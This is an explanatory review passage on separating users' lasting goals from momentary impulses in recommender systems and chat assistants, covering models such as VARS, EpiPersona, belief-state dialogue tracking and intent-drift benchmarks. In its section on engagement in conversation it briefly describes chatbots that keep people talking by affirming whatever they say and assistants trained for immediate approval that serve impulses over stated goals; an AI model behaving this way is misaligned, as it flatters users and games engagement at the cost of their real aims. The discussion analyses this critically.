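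Engagement rose in both field tests, while the "ideal" recommendations in the news experiment got fewer clicks. The surveys probably measured different things. A viewer can truthfully say that a video about a celebrity feud matches her interests and still wish she watched fewer such videos. Returning the next day isn't endorsement either, because it may partly reflect what Agarwal and colleagues would describe as an impulse that hasn't faded yet. The field results are good evidence that asking users can measure their tastes better than clicks do, but much weaker evidence about their lasting goals.

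### When the user has to steer

Users who dislike their recommendations can try to change them by behaving differently. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses how far ahead users must think for this to be worthwhile. In the paper's model, a user's reflective system decides whether to start an item, and her impulsive system decides how long to stay. The algorithm tries to maximise the time users spend, and it updates its estimate of the user's type based on which items she accepts and refuses.

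One of Shirali's examples is a listener who wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she stays for ten songs whenever she starts on the singer and four whenever she starts on calm music. Calm music is worth 10 to her each time, and the singer is worth 8. If she accepts both, the algorithm gets more engagement by offering the singer, however accurately it predicts that she prefers calm music. Calm music produces more engagement only if she accepts the singer less than 40% of the time.

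If most other listeners are happy with the singer, the algorithm starts with the singer by default. One refusal is enough to identify her, because those listeners never refuse, but it costs her the 8 she would have enjoyed. Let $\gamma$ be the weight she puts on the next interaction relative to the current one. Always accepting is worth $8/(1-\gamma)$ to her, and refusing once and then getting calm music is worth $10\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Refusing pays only if $\gamma$ exceeds 0.8. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which for a tempting item worth $r_a$ and a better one worth $r_b$ must satisfy

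$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}.$$

Here she has to look more than five interactions ahead. If the singer were worth 9, she would have to look more than ten ahead. She needs the most foresight when each bad recommendation is only slightly worse than a good one, which is also when the losses are easiest to ignore. A listener with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time and serves the algorithm's objective instead of her own. Present bias, with the $\beta$ of 0.6 from the practice example, raises the threshold from 5 to about 7.7 interactions. If enough other listeners shared her tastes, the algorithm would start with calm music and she would not need to sacrifice anything.

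A button that signals disinterest lowers the burden, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. If each press lowers her payoff by 0.2, the required horizon falls from 5 interactions to 3.5, because she can identify herself by pressing the button and still listen to the singer some of the time. The theory also makes things easier for users by assuming that they know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm correctly works out how each kind of user behaves.

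Steering also distorts the data. The listener refuses songs she would have enjoyed, so a preference model that treats every refusal as dislike will score those songs too low.

### Engagement in a conversation

Shirali extends the argument to chatbots and to language models that developers train to maximise human approval. An engineer may want a quick answer from a system that benefits from long conversations. A therapy chatbot may keep people talking by affirming whatever they say instead of helping them make progress. The analogy with feeds is useful, but chat has no single equivalent of watch time. The closest measures are conversation length, return visits, approving ratings, and the user's choice between two replies.

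These signals can favor opposite behavior. Impulse keeps people on a feed, but at ten at night the student's impulse is to take the finished function and close her laptop. Rewarding long conversations would push the assistant toward hints, which might suit her but would infuriate an engineer who just needs working code. Rewarding approval would push it toward finished code. For the student, then, her choice between the two replies, the kind of judgment developers use to train reward models, is the signal most like a click. Conversation length is ambiguous, like the instructional videos, because a twelve-turn exchange may mean that she is learning or that the assistant keeps misunderstanding her.

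Having to type a message also interrupts the momentum that autoplay creates. In one version of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user chooses each next item from a menu. The previous item no longer carries her along, but the previews can tempt her to continue. If each preview independently has a 20% chance of tempting her, the chance that at least one of three does is 49%. A chat assistant that ends every reply with three suggested questions may restore some of the momentum that typing interrupts, though nobody has tested this extension of the model to chat.

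The biggest difference is that the student can explain herself. A music service can infer from a refusal that she didn't want that song at that moment. If she tells an assistant, "I have an exam in three weeks, so give me hints," she states a goal, a means and a rough scope without having to turn down help she would have liked. She can also say this before the assistant makes a mistake. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) is an attempt to give users of recommender systems similar control through natural language.

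Knowing what a user wants helps only if the system's objective gives that knowledge some weight. In Shirali's model, an algorithm that knows the listener prefers calm music still plays the singer if the listener always accepts the recommendation. Likewise, an assistant trained only to win immediate approval could know that the student wants to learn and still give her finished code at ten o'clock.

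Developers don't need a reflective judgment for every reply. Kleinberg and colleagues propose using scarce survey answers to learn where developers can trust plentiful behavioural data, and the same approach could work for each kind of chat task. If people who approve of a bug fix in the moment nearly always approve of it the next day, immediate ratings are probably good enough for bug fixes. If students often regret the solutions they chose, developers should give those choices less weight in tutoring and rely more on what students said they were trying to do.

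## User models with a slow part and a fast part

A system can check which of a user's wants have lasted so far without asking her which ones will last. To do this, many recommender systems, and more recently some chat assistants, keep two summaries of each user, one that changes slowly and one that changes quickly. The system weighs the two against each other to predict what she wants now.

In the simplest version, both summaries are running averages. Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, proposed this for chat assistants. If $p_t$ is the system's measurement of a preference at turn $t$, the fast summary is the plain average of the last few turns. The slow summary $L_t$ moves a small step toward each new measurement:

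$$L_t = \beta L_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,p_t.$$

Suppose $p_t$ is 1 when the student wants a hint and 0 when she wants finished code. After many requests for hints, she asks for code five times in a row. A five-turn average drops to 0, while the slow average, with $\beta=0.95$, drops only to 0.77. The system can treat this gap as a sign of a possible change. But if she keeps asking for code, the slow average falls below one half by the fourteenth request, and the assistant treats code as her long-term preference.

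Measuring $p_t$ is also a problem. Sun and colleagues estimate preferred reply length and information density from the assistant's own earlier replies, so if the assistant is long-winded, the method would record a preference for long replies whether or not the user had one. They tested the method with questions about long earlier conversations, and better answers to those questions don't show that it tracked anyone's preferences.

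### Two encoders and a learned weight

Recommender systems had by then replaced the averages with neural networks. *Disentangling Long and Short-Term Interests for Recommendation* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes CLSR, a system built for data from the shopping site Taobao and the video app Kuaishou. It has two encoders, networks that turn a user's history into a vector (a list of numbers). The long-term encoder weights all the user's past items by how well they match a fixed description of the user. The short-term encoder processes the items in order and updates its state after each one.

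Having two encoders guarantees nothing, because either could learn to do the other's job, and nobody labels clicks as lasting or passing. Zheng and colleagues therefore made substitute labels from the history itself. The average of all the user's items, $p_l$, stands in for her long-term interests, and the average of the last few, $p_s$, for her short-term ones. Training pushes the two encoders' outputs, $u_l$ and $u_s$, to satisfy four comparisons of similarity:

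$$\text{sim}(u_l,p_l)>\text{sim}(u_l,p_s), \qquad \text{sim}(p_l,u_l)>\text{sim}(p_l,u_s),$$
$$\text{sim}(u_s,p_s)>\text{sim}(u_s,p_l), \qquad \text{sim}(p_s,u_s)>\text{sim}(p_s,u_l).$$

The outputs may still be similar, since someone who only ever buys clothes has the same interest on both timescales. Another network computes a weight $\alpha$ from the history and the candidate item for the mix $\alpha u_l + (1-\alpha)u_s$. A sports fan who has spent the evening browsing books can still get a high $\alpha$ when the candidate is a bicycle.

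On Taobao, CLSR had a 0.895 chance of ranking an item the user clicked above one she didn't. The best earlier system reached 0.891, and an earlier two-part system without the four comparisons reached 0.866. The average $\alpha$ for clicks was 0.34 on Taobao and 0.25 on Kuaishou, so most of the weight went to the fast part.

To check that the two parts had separated, Zheng and colleagues shuffled each history, which removes information about what was recent. Predictions of clicks got worse (from 0.889 to 0.841), and predictions of purchases got slightly better (from 0.862 to 0.879). This is decent evidence that the two parts use different information. Concluding that the slow part holds lasting interests also requires assuming that purchases reflect such interests better than clicks do. The researchers took that assumption from earlier work, but it has exceptions, such as a person who buys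 a suitcase for one trip.

### Where newer recommenders draw the line

*SLSREC* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides a user's history into sessions at pauses, instead of counting back a fixed number of items. On Taobao, a gap of 90 minutes starts a new session. The model draws short-term interests from the current session and long-term interests from all earlier ones. The Taobao data cover only ten days, so "long-term" here means about the past week. Removing the long-term encoder lowered the ranking score from 0.908 to 0.864, while removing the short-term encoder lowered it to 0.656.

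Without its short-term encoder, the system also ranked items worse than NCF, a much older model that ignores the order of events. The long-term half had probably learned to rely on the short-term half, so this result doesn't show that older behaviour hardly matters.

Kuaishou has used the longest histories. Its newer systems generate a code for the next video much as a language model generates the next word. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), one of them handled about a quarter of the app's requests. *GEMs* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to histories of up to 100,000 interactions, split into the latest 256, the rest of the latest 5,000, and everything older. When the system learned weights for the three streams, it put most of the weight on the latest one. Adding the streams together worked better than learned weights, scoring 0.382 rather than 0.354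 on the paper's measure of recall.

They explain that the next video usually resembles recent videos more than older ones, so training on the next choice rewards the system for neglecting the older ones. A reward model that learns its weights from immediate choices would probably learn the same neglect, and the student's request at ten at night would count for more than the exam. Adding the slow and fast parts without learned weights avoids this problem, but the developers then decide how much the past should count.

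In a seven-day test on the main app, the system raised watch time by 0.20% compared with one that used only the latest 256 interactions. Watch time measures engagement, so this gain could reflect users' lasting goals or their momentary preferences.

*Don't Waste It* (2025) trains separate outputs for short-term and long-term interests and predicts further ahead than the next item. The two-part version did slightly worse at predicting the next item but clearly better over the next four or eight. If "long-term" means what a user will keep choosing, it is closer to a lasting goal than a summary of the past is. But a habit she regrets would make her future choices just as predictable as a lasting goal would.

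People also differ in which part predicts them better. In *Compositions of Variant Experts for Integrating Short-Term and Long-Term Preferences* (2025), a long-term model always beat a short-term one for some shoppers on two websites and never did for others. Giving the two parts the same fixed weights for every user will therefore suit some users badly.

### VARS: preference cards and two vectors

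*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-part design to chat. Its system, VARS, leaves the assistant's language model unchanged and learns only which notes about the user to give the model.

A small language model reads the conversation and writes each preference it finds on a "card" with a condition and an action, such as "solving algebra: show each step". In tests it found 97.5% of the preferences, but only 37.7% of what it extracted was correct. Hao and colleagues accept the incorrect preferences because a later stage is supposed to filter them out.

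The system adds up to ten cards that apply everywhere, such as "always respond in Chinese", directly to every prompt. It recognises these cards by words like "always", or by a condition of fewer than three words with no technical term. If the extractor wrote "when tired: give finished code" for the student, the two-word condition would put the card into every prompt, even those she writes when rested.

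The remaining cards compete for three places in the prompt. Each card $i$ has a vector $v_i$, computed from the message in which the user expressed the preference, and a relevance score $s_0(i)$ for the current question. The user has a long-term vector $z^L$ and a short-term vector $z^S$ in the same space, and the system adds a bonus for cards that point in the same direction as these:

$$s(i) = s_0(i) + (2z^L + 5z^S)\cdot v_i.$$

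Both vectors start at zero. The system never resets $z^L$, but it resets $z^S$ to zero at the start of every session and shrinks it by 10% each turn.

The user's next message then serves as feedback. Words like "thanks" or "continue" give a reward $r$ of up to +1, and words like "incorrect" or "redo" give −1. The system subtracts $b$, a running average of the user's past rewards, and multiplies the result by a credit factor $c$, a rough guess at how much the choice of cards had to do with her reaction. For example, $c$ is 0.6 when she is pleased and a relevant card was in the prompt, but only 0.2 when she is displeased despite a relevant card, since the language model is then the likelier culprit. With $a = c\,(r-b)$, the updates are

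$$z^L \leftarrow z^L + 0.01\,a\,(\bar v-\mu), \qquad z^S \leftarrow 0.9\,z^S + 0.05\,a\,(\bar v-\mu).$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average vector of the cards the system used, and $\mu$ is the average vector of all the candidates, with each card $i$ weighted by $e^{s(i)}$ divided by the sum of these values over all candidates. So good feedback moves both user vectors toward the cards in the prompt, and bad feedback moves them away.

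Suppose there are only two cards, one for hints with the vector (1, 0) and one for finished code with (0, 1). They are equally relevant and only one fits in the prompt. Each has a probability of 0.5, so $\mu$ is (0.5, 0.5). The system uses the code card, and the student replies "thanks". With $r=1$, $b=0$ and $c=0.6$, the factor $a$ is 0.6, and the vectors become

$$z^L = 0.01\times0.6\times(-0.5,\,0.5) = (-0.003,\;0.003),$$
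$$z^S = 0.05\times0.6\times(-0.5,\,0.5) = (-0.015,\;0.015).$$

On the next turn, the bonus is +0.081 for code and −0.081 for hints, which raises the probability of the code card from 50% to 54%. When a new session begins, $z^S$ returns to zero and the probability falls to 50.3%.

The two vectors receive the same evidence and differ only in the size of their updates and how quickly those updates fade. The student's "thanks" at ten at night goes into the long-term vector exactly as a considered judgment the next morning would.

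### What the VARS experiments show

Hao and colleagues tested VARS on MultiSessionCollab, a benchmark in which a language model plays users who want help with maths and code. Each of the 60 simulated users had about 43 style preferences and took part in 60 sessions of up to ten turns. The strongest comparison method was "reflection", where the assistant writes a summary after each session and reads it in later ones.

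| Method | Tasks solved | Sessions that ran out of turns | User's tokens per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 193.6 |
| Reflection | 54.4% | 28.8% | 207.5 |
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% | 232.9 |
| Full history in the prompt | 52.4% | 31.4% | 213.7 |
| Retrieved cards without user vectors | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188.4 |
| All extracted preferences in the prompt | 50.9% | 33.4% | 226.8 |

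The gain in solved tasks over reflection is not significant (p = 0.276), but the simulated users typed about 7% less (p = 0.021) and fewer sessions ran out of turns (p = 0.046). These p-values come from one-sided tests, which test only for improvement. Two-sided tests would double them, and only the reduction in typing would remain significant at the 5% level. Since an assistant with no memory solved almost as many tasks as either method, memory mostly affected how much the users had to type. The assistant was an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, and a current model might make better use of the same notes.

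VARS beat retrieval without user vectors by 3.2 points, and Hao and colleagues credit the vectors because the two versions are otherwise the same. This is hard to believe because the vectors are so small. After 60 sessions, the long-term vectors had an average length of 0.0033, shorter than the single step in the two-card example. If the card vectors have lengths of about one, as is usual, the long-term bonus could change a card's score by at most 0.007. That would decide which card goes into the prompt only when two cards were almost tied. Some other difference between the runs may explain part of the gap.

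A separate ablation, an experiment that switches off one component at a time, used GPT-4o-mini as the assistant on hard maths problems. Its vectors were nearly 90 times longer. The success rate was 74.0% with both vectors, 72.7% with only the short-term one, 71.3% with only the long-term one and 70.0% with neither. The timeout rates, in the same order, were 10.7%, 12.7%, 14.7% and 14.0%. The order of the success rates is encouraging, but each version had only 150 sessions, so the best and worst differ by six successful sessions.

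Hao and colleagues also checked whether users with similar preferences had similar long-term vectors. Across all 1,770 pairs of users, the rank correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.040 (p = 0.093), which explains less than 0.2% of the variation in ranks. The p-value is probably too low, because it matches a test that treats the pairs as independent, although each user appears in 59 of them.

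The result looks better when comparing only the extremes. The quarter of pairs with the most similar preferences had slightly more similar vectors than the quarter with the least similar preferences (p = 0.021). Hao and colleagues see this as evidence that the long-term vector captures stable preferences, and note that the short-term vector's correlation was only 0.010. But chance alone could produce a gap about as large as the one between 0.010 and the long-term vector's 0.040. The vectors may contain a little information about what users want, but a developer couldn't use them to determine a user's lasting preferences.

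The benchmark also can't show whether VARS separates lasting preferences from momentary ones, because the simulated users' preferences never change. Most of these preferences apply only in certain situations. For example, one user wants a similar practice problem after each solution when practising for an exam, but direct help when frustrated. The short-term vector can reflect the current situation, but no simulated user wants something in the moment and later regrets it.

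### *EpiPersona*: shared codes in a reward model

*EpiPersona* builds the split between slow and fast parts into the reward model itself, whereas VARS changes the assistant's input. First, for each comparison the user has already made, a language model receives the conversation, the chosen and rejected replies, and an instruction to infer the stable preference behind the choice. It outputs a vector instead of a written explanation.

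The method then replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed-size list of vectors that all users share. The codebook has 256 entries for one dataset and 64 for the other. Someone who prefers direct answers about work and someone who prefers them when shopping might share an entry that represents a general wish to save time. Sharing entries lets the model learn about a user from other people's data, which helps because most users supply only a few comparisons.

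The user's codes, $Z_u$, form the slow part, and the current conversation, or "episode", forms the fast part. One network takes the codes and a candidate reply $y$ in its conversation and returns a score $R(Z_u, y)$. Training uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, plus one term that keeps the vectors close to their codes and another that spreads users over many codes. A second version writes a description of what the user probably wants in the current episode, and another language model uses it to predict her choice.

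The researchers tested both versions on users and conversations that were not in the training data. PRISM contains ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries, many on controversial topics. Arena contains people's votes for the better of two replies from anonymous models. The table gives accuracy with 95% intervals, and guessing would score 50%.

| Version and dataset | *EpiPersona* | Best alternative | Without personalisation |
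|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, PRISM | 60.2 ± 1.8% | 58.3 ± 1.8% | 56.6 ± 1.5% |
| Scores, Arena | 59.6 ± 5.7% | 56.8 ± 5.6% | 51.9 ± 5.3% |
| Descriptions, PRISM | 59.4 ± 1.3% | 57.5 ± 1.3% | 56.3 ± 1.3% |
| Descriptions, Arena | 66.1 ± 4.0% | 64.9 ± 4.1% | 64.4 ± 3.9% |

On PRISM, both versions clearly beat the same approach without personalisation, but their lead over the best alternative is less certain because the intervals overlap. With a model of 8 billion parameters instead of 3 billion, the scoring version's lead on PRISM shrank to 0.3 points. Arena has only 284 test pairs, so the 1.2-point lead in the last row comes from three or four of them.

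The best argument for the split comes from conversations unlike those in the user's history. *EpiPersona*'s accuracy was 0.043 lower on these than on familiar ones, while the accuracy of two methods that describe users in words fell by 0.178 and 0.144. *EpiPersona* beat the better of these two methods by about 5% on the unfamiliar conversations. These figures imply that this method was ahead of *EpiPersona* by at least five points on the familiar ones. That would make sense, because reducing a history to a few shared codes discards details that help when a similar question comes up again. A tutoring assistant that sees the same kinds of exercise every day might need those details more than the codes.

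A preference can carry over to a new topic without being lasting, though. The encoder is instructed to infer stable preferences, but the comparisons have no dates, and nobody checked later whether the users still wanted the same things. If the student chose finished code in both Python and statistics because she was tired on both evenings, the method could record a general preference for finished answers.

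Other work on personalised rewards splits preferences by criteria other than how long they last. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates what the whole population likes from what one person likes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, train a model with one branch for a user's own interests and another for her tendency to follow the crowd. They acknowledge that separate branches do not guarantee that the model separates the two, and they add training objectives that push the branches apart. Likewise, giving slow and fast preferences their own branches does not guarantee that a model will separate them.

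### How a repeated impulse becomes a stored goal

| System | What goes into the slow part | What goes into the fast part | How the system combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLSR, by Zheng and colleagues | The whole history | The latest items, in order | Learned weight |
| SLSRec, by Zhou and colleagues | All sessions before the current one | The current session | Learned weight |
| GEMs, by Zhou and colleagues | Interactions before the latest 256 | The latest 256 | Plain sum |
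| VARS, by Hao and colleagues | All feedback so far | Feedback from this session, fading each turn | Fixed weights |
| *EpiPersona* | Codes for past choices | The current conversation | One network reads both |

None of these systems has direct evidence of what the user is trying to achieve, and choices alone aren't enough to determine how much of a preference is lasting. The designers therefore use a rule to decide which behaviour goes in the slow part and which goes in the fast part.

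For the student who is tired in most of her sessions, a slow average of her choices settles near 0.33, her overall rate of picking hints, and the system would treat that as a long-term liking for code. Making the average slower only brings it closer to 0.33. A single unusual evening barely changes a slow average, but an impulse that returns every evening becomes most of what the system has stored about her.

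*Remembering What Lasts, Adapting to What Changes* (Hou, 2026) addresses part of this problem with a recommender called MATE. A new interaction changes MATE's long-term memory only if similar ones occurred in at least two separate earlier months, the earliest at least 30 days ago. Interactions from the last seven days don't count. MATE weights the change by the share of earlier active months that contain a similar interaction. A single weekend of watching one kind of film therefore can't change the long-term memory, however many films it included. On three datasets, MATE ranked the items users chose next 7.0 to 13.2% better than the strongest alternative.

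Hou's rule detects recurrence well, which is useful for recommending films. But the student's most important goal, her exam, is recent and will be over in three weeks, so it would never enter the long-term memory. Her old habit of asking for the answer would enter easily, even though she regrets it and endorses it less than any of her other preferences.

Goals are also easy to miss because people may state them only once. If she mentions the exam in one message, a slow average with $\beta=0.95$ gives that message 5% of the weight at first and less than half of that after fourteen more turns. Each new request for code also starts at 5%. VARS does better because it stores the statement itself on a card, though the card must still be selected for the prompt. An explicit list of what the user currently wants would avoid that selection step, but somebody has to keep the list up to date.

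A system can also select what to store by its content instead of its frequency. In *Personalize-then-Store* (2026), a language model classifies each finished session as part of a long-running task or as a passing matter, and the system stores nothing from the passing ones. This could record an exam that the student mentions only once. But the model classifies the session as a whole, and hers contains both the exam and "just give me the code, I'm tired", so the system has to store the goal and the impulse together or lose both.

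Developers could instead give the two parts different evidence. The update rule in VARS accepts any number as a reward, so the short-term vector could keep learning from the student's reply at ten at night while the long-term vector learned only from what she said about her goals or, the next morning, how she judged the session. Hao and colleagues didn't test this. The long-term vector would get far fewer updates, but her nightly requests for code would no longer change it.

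## Tracking a goal while the user revises it

Long before chat assistants existed, designers of telephone booking systems worked out how to keep an explicit list of what a user wants. A restaurant system, for example, had a form with a few slots, such as type of food, area and price range. Each slot took one value from a fixed list, and together the values described the caller's goal. Dialogue state tracking is the task of keeping this form up to date.

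Speech recognition errors made it hard to track a user's goal. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reports that recognisers got 15 to 30% of words wrong in many real settings, such as public places and cars. An unexpected word could mean that the caller had changed her mind or that the system had misheard her. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Observations for Dialogue Management* (Williams, Poupart and Young) describes a customer who orders a small pepperoni pizza. When the system asks about the crust, he answers "uh just normal", and the recogniser outputs "large normal" with a confidence of 0.35. A system that stores one value per slot has to overwrite "small" or ignore "large", and either rule will sometimes be wrong.

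A belief state avoids that choice by holding a probability for every possible value. Leaving out the parts of Young and colleagues' formula that track the caller's exact words and the history of the call, the update after each turn is

$$b_{t+1}(g') = \eta\,P(o_{t+1}\mid g',a_t)\sum_{g}P(g'\mid g,a_t)\,b_t(g).$$

Here $b_t(g)$ is the probability that the goal is $g$, $a_t$ is the system's latest action, and $o_{t+1}$ is the input it then received from the caller. The sum covers every old goal $g$ from which the caller could have moved to the new goal $g'$. The term in front of the sum weights each possible goal by how well it explains that input, and $\eta$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

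### How the assumed rate of change affects one remark

Suppose the price slot has only two values, "cheap" and "expensive", and the system assigns "cheap" a probability of 0.9. The caller then asks for "something nicer". A caller who now wants an expensive restaurant would say this with probability 0.7. One who still wants a cheap restaurant would say it with probability 0.1, perhaps meaning a nicer area.

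If the designers assume a 5% chance that the goal changes at each turn, the belief in "expensive" before the remark is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14. After the remark it is

$$\frac{0.14\times0.7}{0.14\times0.7+0.86\times0.1}\approx0.53.$$

With an assumed 30% chance of change, the belief rises from 0.34 before the remark to 0.78 after it. The caller used the same words in both cases, but one system rates a change of mind about as likely as not and the other rates it fairly likely.

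The drawback of a higher rate is that it makes the system forget. The last column below assumes that the caller says nothing about price for five turns and that her silence is no evidence either way.

| Assumed chance of change per turn | Belief in "expensive" after one remark | Remarks needed to overturn a 99.9% belief in "cheap" | Belief in "cheap", initially 0.9, after five silent turns |
|---|---|---|---|
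| 0% | 0.44 | 4 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.53 | 2 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.78 | 1 | 0.50 |

A high rate would quickly reflect a real change in the student's plans but lose an exam that she mentioned only once. A low rate would keep the exam but be slow to reflect a switch to another course. Designers could give each slot its own rate, low for the exam and high for jokes, but they would then have decided which of her wants are lasting before she typed anything.

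The rate can also depend on what the system has just said. Williams and colleagues give the example of a traveller who may accept an indirect flight after learning there are no direct ones. A refusal from the assistant could similarly lead a student to change a request.

Many early systems set the rate of goal change to zero. Young and colleagues' Hidden Information State model, for example, normally treated the goal as constant. Thomson and Young (2010), in *Bayesian update of dialogue state*, made goal changes practical to compute by using one probability for keeping the current value and a single, smaller probability for switching to any given alternative. Computing time then grew in proportion to the number of values instead of its square.

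Belief tracking also raises the probability of a goal when a caller keeps asking for it. Young and colleagues count this as an advantage because a single recognition error then does less damage. That works when errors differ from turn to turn, but the student's nightly requests for code would distort a belief state as they do a slow average. A slot also holds only one current goal, so the tracker would treat "hints, but not tonight" as a change of goal followed by a change back.

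### From probabilities to edits

The first Dialog State Tracking Challenge, a competition between trackers, used calls about bus timetables and assumed that each caller wanted the same journey throughout. *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014) describes its successor, which drew 31 entries, used calls about restaurants and included callers whose goals changed.

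Later trackers increasingly chose whether to keep, update or delete each slot's old value instead of recomputing the whole form at every turn. This saves computation because most slots stay the same on most turns, and a person can read the edits to see where the tracker went wrong. But an edit such as "price: expensive" doesn't record whether the tracker gave that value a probability of 0.53 or 0.99, so the rest of the system can't use that information.

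*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers open-ended chat, where a fixed form doesn't work. It represents what the user wants as a set of short statements in ordinary language, which can be added, deleted or replaced. Its benchmark, IntentFlux, takes tasks that already have automatic graders, such as programming problems and database queries, and turns each into a conversation that ends with the original request.

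The simulated user introduces two kinds of information that later become outdated. A "variant" is a value that the user later replaces, such as a different programming language. A "decoy" is a requirement that the user later withdraws. The researchers kept a decoy only if obeying it would lower the answer's grade.

Eight models fully solved 58 to 64% of 125 tasks when they received the final request in one message. These rates are close to the practical maximum because only 83 of the tasks have right-or-wrong answers. In the conversations with the most revisions, the same models fully solved 18 to 26%. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 59% to 18%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 63% to 26%.

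Long conversations might cause such a drop even if the user never revised anything. Zhang and colleagues tested this with one of the models by stating the whole request in the first message and having the user confirm in each later turn that nothing had changed. The model averaged 0.734 in these conversations, close to its 0.778 for a single message, but only 0.469 in matching conversations with revisions. Length alone therefore explains little of the overall loss, though on school maths problems the model scored no better without revisions than with them.

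Part of the gap may instead come from having to collect scattered information, because this control presents all the requirements together, whereas the revised conversations spread them over many turns.

### Which changes are hardest to follow

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested three kinds of change separately. The user could reveal another detail, revise an earlier one, or switch to a related task that keeps some of the details. The table gives GPT-5.5's accuracy when each kind occurred twice in a conversation.

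| Conversation | School maths | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request in one message | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Two further details | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Two revisions | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Two switches of task | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| All six changes | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

Two revisions did little harm. Scattered details did much more harm in web search, which supports the other explanation for part of the IntentFlux result. Switching tasks was hardest for maths and database queries. Revisions appeared to improve the software results, but the gain was only two extra successes on 50 tasks. Some other models scored zero on software repair after all six changes, but at least some of them ran out of permitted tool calls, so their scores may not mean that they misunderstood the user.

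A switch is difficult because the model has to drop some old details and keep others. When the student moves from exercises to making a revision sheet, her exam and her request for Spanish still matter, but her request for hints instead of solutions may not. Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current intent after each turn of the maths conversations. It was right 96% of the time with two revisions, but 82% with two switches.

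Models are also better at noticing that something has changed than at working out what. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as recognising a withdrawal if its new database query drops any earlier element, and as resolving it only if the query also returns the right result. Models recognised withdrawals much more often than they resolved them, mainly because they struggled to infer which element the user had withdrawn. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that models often left out a deleted requirement correctly, but commonly put a replacement value in the wrong place in tasks that called software functions.

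### Giving the model the current state

Zhang and colleagues built a tracker called StateForge for these conversations. After every user message, a language model updates the list of active requirements. The tracker keeps the user's own statements separate from conclusions the assistant drew from them, so that deleting a statement also removes whatever depended on it. If the student switched from Python to statistics, for example, a study plan built around Python should also be removed. The system then places the current list just before the latest message.

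| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Final request in one message | 0.778 |
| Conversation and the true final state | 0.549 |
| Conversation and StateForge's estimate | 0.467 |
| Compacted conversation | 0.392 |
| Conversation alone | 0.367 |
| Running summary of the conversation | 0.354 |

The tracker improved the score by 0.100 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.171), closing about a quarter of the gap between the scores for the conversation alone and for a single message. A perfect tracker would close 44% of it. The remaining errors occurred even when the model had the correct list, because the old requirements were still in the conversation above it.

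The format of the list may not matter. In a second run, StateForge scored 0.428, while a neutral recap that used the same number of model calls and a similar amount of text scored 0.441, a difference well within the margin of error. Tack and colleagues also found that restating the full current intent at every turn raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75% on database queries after task switches. Models probably benefit from a fresh statement of what the user wants now, whether as a structured state or ordinary prose.

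Keeping this statement accurate doesn't require an especially large model. A tracker with 9 billion parameters did about as well as one with 122 billion. A 2-billion-parameter tracker did much worse until the researchers trained it on the larger tracker's behaviour, which raised its score from 0.266 to 0.445.

### Knowing the rules and following them

*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) studies how models track formatting rules that users add, amend and revoke during a conversation. A program can check these rules, which include word limits and required closing phrases. In the paper, the state contains the active rules and "tombstones", which mark rules the user has withdrawn or replaced. A model "relapses" if its reply follows a withdrawn rule, counting only rules that replies rarely satisfy by chance.

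They first trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to write out the state and then answer, using only examples in which the answer followed the state. With familiar kinds of rule, the trained model gave the exact state on 92% of turns. But its relapse rate rose from 11% to 26%, apparently because training on rule-following had also made it more likely to follow withdrawn rules.

Varshney and Yadav next trained the model on 931 pairs of replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same conversation. The preferred reply passed every check, and most of the rejected replies followed a withdrawn rule. The training used direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the assistant itself instead of training a separate reward model. Relapse fell to 4% with familiar rules, and from 25% to 9% on a test that included new kinds of rule. The model's accuracy at writing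 out the state hardly changed.

When every rejected reply in the pairs broke an active rule, relapse on the harder test rose to 28%, so the contents of the pairs mattered a good deal. A reward model could have the same problem. If its training data rarely include replies that obey a withdrawn request, it has little chance to learn that such replies are bad, however many other comparisons the data contain.

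Listing withdrawn rules in the prompt can also make a model more likely to follow them. The untrained model went back to following withdrawn rules 15% of the time when the prompt listed only the active rules, but 38% of the time when it also listed the withdrawn ones under a heading telling the model not to follow them. A developer may want to keep a superseded preference on file, but should be careful about showing it to the model. This result comes from a small model, and larger ones may do better. The training also lowered accuracy on a general test of single instructions from 72.5% to 66.0%.

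Models can stop following a rule even when the user never revises it. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 50-turn conversations with rules taken from real chats. When the user gave one rule in the first message and never changed it, average accuracy across 11 models fell by 26% by the last turn. When users added rules one at a time, up to three, it fell by 63%. When a new rule replaced the old one, accuracy returned to roughly its starting level and then declined again.

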